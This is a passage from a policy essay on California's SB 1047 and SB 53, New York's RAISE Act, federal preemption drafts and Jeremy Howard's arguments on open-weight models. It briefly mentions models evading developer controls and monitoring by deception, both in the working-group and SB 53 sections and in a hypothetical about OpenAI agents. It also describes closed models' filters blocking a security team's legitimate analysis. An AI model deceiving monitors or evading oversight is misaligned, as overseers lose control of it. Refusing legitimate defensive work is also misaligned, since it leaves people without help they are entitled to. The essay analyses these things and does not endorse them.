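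Howard's point about research access is stronger. Researchers need the weights to study what happens inside a model and to test how easily someone can remove its safeguards. R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047*, which opposed the bill, made the same argument about research into safety and the inner workings of models. Its signatories accepted that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but worried that it would gradually end open release near the frontier. The harm to research would depend on how much researchers can learn from smaller models, and on whether companies would let outsiders study the weights of larger ones.

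Howard also warned that concentrating control in a few companies creates single points of failure. The Hugging Face breach is good evidence of this. When the company tried to analyse the attack with closed models, their safety filters blocked its requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. None of the attacker's data, or the passwords and keys it referred to, left the company's systems.

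This is one case, described by a company whose business depends on open models. Closed developers could also fix part of the problem by approving security teams in advance. But a defender under attack cannot wait for approval, and may not want to send sensitive data to another company.

So one version of the model helped a defender in July, and a later version produced attacks on Firefox in October. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend judging such cases by marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. For open models in 2024, they judged this risk low for finding software flaws but substantial for making intimate images of people without their consent. They also think closed models have a notable advantage, because their owners can review past requests and identify malicious users.

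Open models trail closed ones, so an open release mostly makes an existing ability available without monitoring, some months later. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the delay in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Defenders can use the better closed models during that time to find and repair security flaws. The delay helps much less against biological weapons, because a few months is too short to develop and distribute a vaccine. Howard's claim is therefore plausible for much of cybersecurity, where defenders benefit from open models too. It is weakest for biological weapons, where one successful attack could kill many people and outside scrutiny of the model would do little to help the victims.

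### The prediction about Chinese models

Howard warned in June 2024 that restricting Californian AI would make Americans who wanted full access to models rely increasingly on Chinese software. Newsom vetoed the bill, but the leading open models are Chinese anyway. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, while Amazon's open model Ergo was 177 days behind.

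American open models fell behind even though SB 1047 never became law. They might be even further behind if it had, so this does not refute Howard's prediction about what would happen if the bill passed. Howard wrote in 2024 that two Chinese open models were already generally stronger than Meta's Llama 3, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic rarely released significant models.

Commercial reasons probably explain much of the difference. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled an earlier model, Kimi K3, because it did not have enough computing power. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines and helps Moonshot compete with American companies that keep theirs private. A company that already has plenty of computing power and paying customers has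 less reason to publish its weights.

The Chinese lead also weakens the case for restricting American releases. If a criminal can already download Kimi, an American model that is 84 days further behind adds little risk. Wiener wrote that SB 1047 would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. That could include Chinese companies, but California would struggle to stop one in Beijing from publishing a model. A limit on release works much better if the countries with leading developers agree on it.

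Relying on Chinese open models has drawbacks, such as the censorship that Leonard Lin found in Qwen 2. But Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so it did not have to trust a Chinese company with its data. That is safer than using a Chinese online service, although a downloaded model could still contain hidden flaws.

### Howard's proposal of June 2026

On 10 June 2026 Howard proposed an "easy solution" for people who want to slow down AI systems that help build better ones. The company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, and everyone else would have access to it. In the thread, which Willison reproduced on his blog, Howard argued that the frontier would then by definition stop advancing and no company would gain too much power. He added that he did not want a slowdown himself, and would rather "open it up and democratize it as much as possible".

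Much of this agrees with what he wrote in 2024. He still wants wide access and still worries most about concentrated power. The proposal also restricts what a company does with a model, including use inside the company, which his definition of deployment also covered.

But the use Howard would restrict is AI development, which in 2024 he asked lawmakers to leave alone while regulating usage. When a company uses one model to build the next, a rule about the first model's use is also a rule about the second model's development. Howard offered the restriction as a test of other people's sincerity, so he has not abandoned his position, but his distinction between usage and development does not work in this case.

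Howard's proposal would not necessarily stop the frontier from advancing. A second-placed company with access to the best model could use it to build a better one and take the lead. The new leader would have to stop using its own best model for research, and a third company could overtake it in the same way. The leader could also keep doing research with its older models. The proposal would spread power more widely, but it could slow progress only if the companies with access to the best model also refrained from using it to build better ones.

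## The veto and the laws that followed

The California Senate first passed SB 1047 on 21 May 2024 by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed an amended version on 28 August by 48 to 16 (California State Assembly, *Assembly Journal*, 2024), and the Senate then accepted the changes by 30 to 9. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, according to Bustamante's legal note for the European Audiovisual Observatory, which also gives both Senate votes.

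Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed the bill, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. Howard had predicted the bill would favour big companies with closed models. Google and OpenAI evidently did not expect to gain much from it, though a company can oppose a law even if it would hurt its rivals more.

### Newsom's reasons

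Newsom had signalled his doubts on 17 September, at a technology conference in San Francisco. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) reported that he was worried about the state's competitiveness and was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which hypothetical. The law firm Covington & Burling quotes him more fully as fearing a chilling effect "particularly in the open source community". That was also Howard's main concern, but Newsom mentioned neither open source nor Howard in his veto message, and nothing in it shows that Howard influenced him.

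In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom complained that the bill ignored whether AI was deployed in "high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Howard's April letter had similarly asked for rules on uses such as healthcare and critical infrastructure. Newsom added that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. That is misleading, because the bill required the developer to assess the model as a whole and imposed no safety duties on a company that used the model to answer customers' emails.

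Newsom also objected to thresholds based on cost and computation. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the largest ones, or more dangerous, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". Howard had complained in April that the bill covered too many models. His June proposal kept the compute threshold and applied it to systems, so Newsom's objection applies to that proposal too. The objection fits better with the rules Howard proposed in April, which would cover a small model used in a hospital but not a large one that only wrote birthday cards.

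Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wanted safety protocols, "proactive guardrails" and severe consequences for bad actors. He thought the state might have to act without Congress, but that it should do so only on the basis of "empirical evidence and science". Better evidence of danger could therefore resolve much of Newsom's objection but not Howard's, because Howard argued that models are neither safe nor unsafe, whatever a developer's tests find.

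### The supporters' replies

Wiener replied that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill lacked an empirical basis, since leading AI researchers had helped write it. He also said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill. He added that the veto left the companies with voluntary commitments that nobody could enforce.

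Zvi Mowshowitz answered the veto message line by line on his AI blog, thezvi. He did not believe that Newsom had vetoed the bill for covering too few models. He argued that a lower threshold would have made a veto more likely, and noted that Newsom had been worrying about a chilling effect only weeks earlier. Mowshowitz suspected that the reason was lobbying or Newsom's presidential ambitions, but he offered no direct evidence for either.

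Newsom's position is more consistent than Mowshowitz allows. Someone who would regulate small models that help run a power grid and leave large customer-service models alone can reject size as the measure without wanting a tougher bill. But this reasoning suits everyday harms better than the ones SB 1047 addressed, because a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous even if its developer sells it for customer service.

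Mowshowitz made that point about rules on use in general. He argued that people can quickly turn a capable general-purpose model to any function, and that a developer that has published the weights has "zero control" over which function they choose. He also expected such rules to cost ordinary businesses more than SB 1047 would have, because every company that deployed AI would face a growing list of things it had to prevent, often as absolute requirements instead of a duty of reasonable care. Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, shared this worry and pointed out that California already required would-be state contractors to document all their uses of generative AI.

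Developers of open models would not necessarily escape regulation either. Shortly before the veto, Newsom signed AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data before they make a generative AI system available to Californians. It has no exemption for open models, and Mowshowitz read it as covering people who modify someone else's model. So a hobbyist who fine-tunes a small open model could have a duty under AB 2013 but none under SB 1047.

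Mowshowitz also saw no substantial movement in technology shares on 17 September, when the bill's chances on the betting site Polymarket fell from 46 to 20 per cent, or on the first trading day after the veto. This is some evidence against the prediction that SB 1047 would badly damage the AI industry. It is little help in judging the effect on open source, because a loss to researchers and small developers might never show up in the share price of a company like Nvidia.

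### What the working group advised

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. The group published it in June 2025. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that followed, quotes the report's main recommendations.

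The group agreed with Newsom that a single threshold was inadequate, but it did not tell lawmakers to abandon thresholds. It pointed to the European Union's AI Act, which by default treats a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 1047's figure, as posing systemic risk. European regulators can also consider other measures, such as test results and the number of users, and a scientific panel can alert them to dangerous models below the threshold. The group wanted lawmakers to be able to update the numbers and replace the measures.

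It also recommended that they focus on marginal risk, with search engines as one point of comparison. It supported oversight of how companies use a model internally, because a sufficiently capable model might learn to get around its developer's controls. None of this matches Howard's advice to regulate uses and leave developers alone.

### SB 53, stage by stage

Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53.

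SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The table is based on the copy of the statute in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

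| Stage | What SB 53 requires | Change from SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Large developers' frameworks must cover the security of unreleased weights | No shutdown capability |
| Internal use | Large developers' frameworks must cover the risks, including a model evading oversight; they send the state summaries of their assessments, by default every three months | No ban on using a dangerous model |
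| Release, or access for outside users | All frontier developers publish a short report on the model; large ones add their risk assessments | No ban on releasing a dangerous model |
| Afterwards | All frontier developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No annual audit; SB 1047 allowed 72 hours for reports |
| Use by other companies | Nothing | None |

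SB 53 kept SB 1047's compute threshold, published safety plan, whistleblower protections and plan for CalCompute. It dropped the general duty of reasonable care and the rules for computing cluster operators. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, compared with about $10 million for a first violation involving the cheapest model that SB 1047 covered. The penalty section covers only large developers, so it sets no fine for a smaller one that fails to publish its report.

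*California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a client note from the law firm Latham & Watkins, says that SB 53 focuses primarily on the development of frontier models. The law does place its duties on developers, and none on a hospital or a homework app. But the description is less accurate about when those duties apply, because the most specific ones begin when a developer uses a model internally or offers it to others, and SB 53 does not stop anyone from training a model.

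The law also selects models by size and does not account for the setting in which people deploy them, two features that Newsom criticised in 2024. The legislature conceded in its findings that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. Newsom's signature suggests that he could accept a threshold based on size if the duties attached to it were light enough.

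Those duties may miss serious events. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that late amendments had made several kinds of incident reportable only if they cause actual harm. Loss of control of a model, for example, counts only if it kills or injures someone. OpenAI would probably not have had to report the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face as a loss of control. It might have had to report the breach if its agents had used deception to evade its monitoring in a way that materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

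### How SB 53 treats open models

SB 53 neither exempts open models nor sets special rules for them. It defines "deploy", which SB 1047 had left undefined. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by letting outsiders use, alter or copy it, or build it into other software. Publishing a model's weights therefore requires the same report as selling access to a chatbot.

This avoids the main difficulty Howard raised. A developer has to publish its assessment, avoid misleading statements and follow its own framework, but it does not have to show that an open model will remain safe after strangers fine-tune it. The duty to secure weights covers only unreleased ones, so it ends when the developer publishes them. Someone who fine-tunes an open model with little computing power does not become a frontier developer, because the definition depends on the computing power that person has used. The makers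 of Dolphin, the retrained version of Qwen 2, would have had no duties.

A drawback of SB 53 is that it would not stop a company from publishing the weights of a model it knew to be dangerous, if the company's own framework allowed this and it described the risks honestly. Howard wanted to protect open release, and on that point the law is much closer to his position than SB 1047 was.

SB 53 also keeps the "machine-based system" wording that Howard criticised in SB 1047. But a court is unlikely to read the phrase as excluding large models, because the law defines frontier models by their training.

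### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Much like SB 1047, that version would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53, without that prohibition.

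The agreed version therefore regulates much the same stages of development and deployment as California's law. Large developers must explain how they secure unreleased weights and manage risks from internal use, and must publish information about a model when they deploy it. The act does not treat open models separately. New York is stricter in some respects, as it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

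### The federal debate

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft that uses the distinction between development and use to divide power between the federal government and the states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would for three years override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but leave state laws on use and deployment alone.

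The draft only partly resembles Howard's position, because it would replace the states' rules on developers with federal ones. It would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks that cover stolen weights and internal use, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

The draft also shows how hard it is to sort laws into those that regulate development and those that regulate deployment. A document from Trahan's office listed AB 2013 among the laws the draft would override, although AB 2013's duty applies when a developer makes a system publicly available. It also said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, though much of SB 53 concerns internal use and deployment. The draft itself does not distinguish federalizing these laws from overriding them. Trahan's office seems to have counted any duty on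 a developer as regulation of development, which is close to Howard's original broad use of the word.

Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement that the draft would set a maximum for state laws instead of a minimum and stop states from responding to new harms, according to Roll Call. Obernolte and Trahan can answer that their bar expires after three years and does not affect laws on use. But until it expires, a state worried about the release of a dangerous model could do little about it.

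A Senate draft would go further. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, to give the federal government power to block unsafe models, and to override state AI laws. The first two resemble the parts of SB 1047 that California dropped, but officials would make the final decision instead of the developer. Neither draft appears to have become law by early December 2026, so SB 53 remains in force.

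### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed rules that would regulate development more heavily than SB 53 does. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls for legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the leading companies. The government could block risky training, and companies would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

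The power to block training resembles the ban on starting risky training that California's legislature cut from SB 1047 in June 2024. The waiting period, like Howard's June 2026 proposal, restricts the use of the best models for frontier research, but Howard would have given everyone else access to the leading model.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to an Axios report in December, meaning that companies shape rules to suit themselves, usually at the expense of smaller rivals. Howard made much the same objection to SB 1047 when he warned that only large companies could afford to comply. Amodei's plan, which is still a proposal for legislation, would restrict Anthropic too, and rules limited to the leading companies would spare most startups. But a company trying to catch up could find outside testing and resident evaluators harder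 to afford than Anthropic would, and a developer that publishes its model weights could suffer if the government judged models by what people might do with those weights. How serious these problems are depends on which companies the rules cover and who decides that a training run is too risky.
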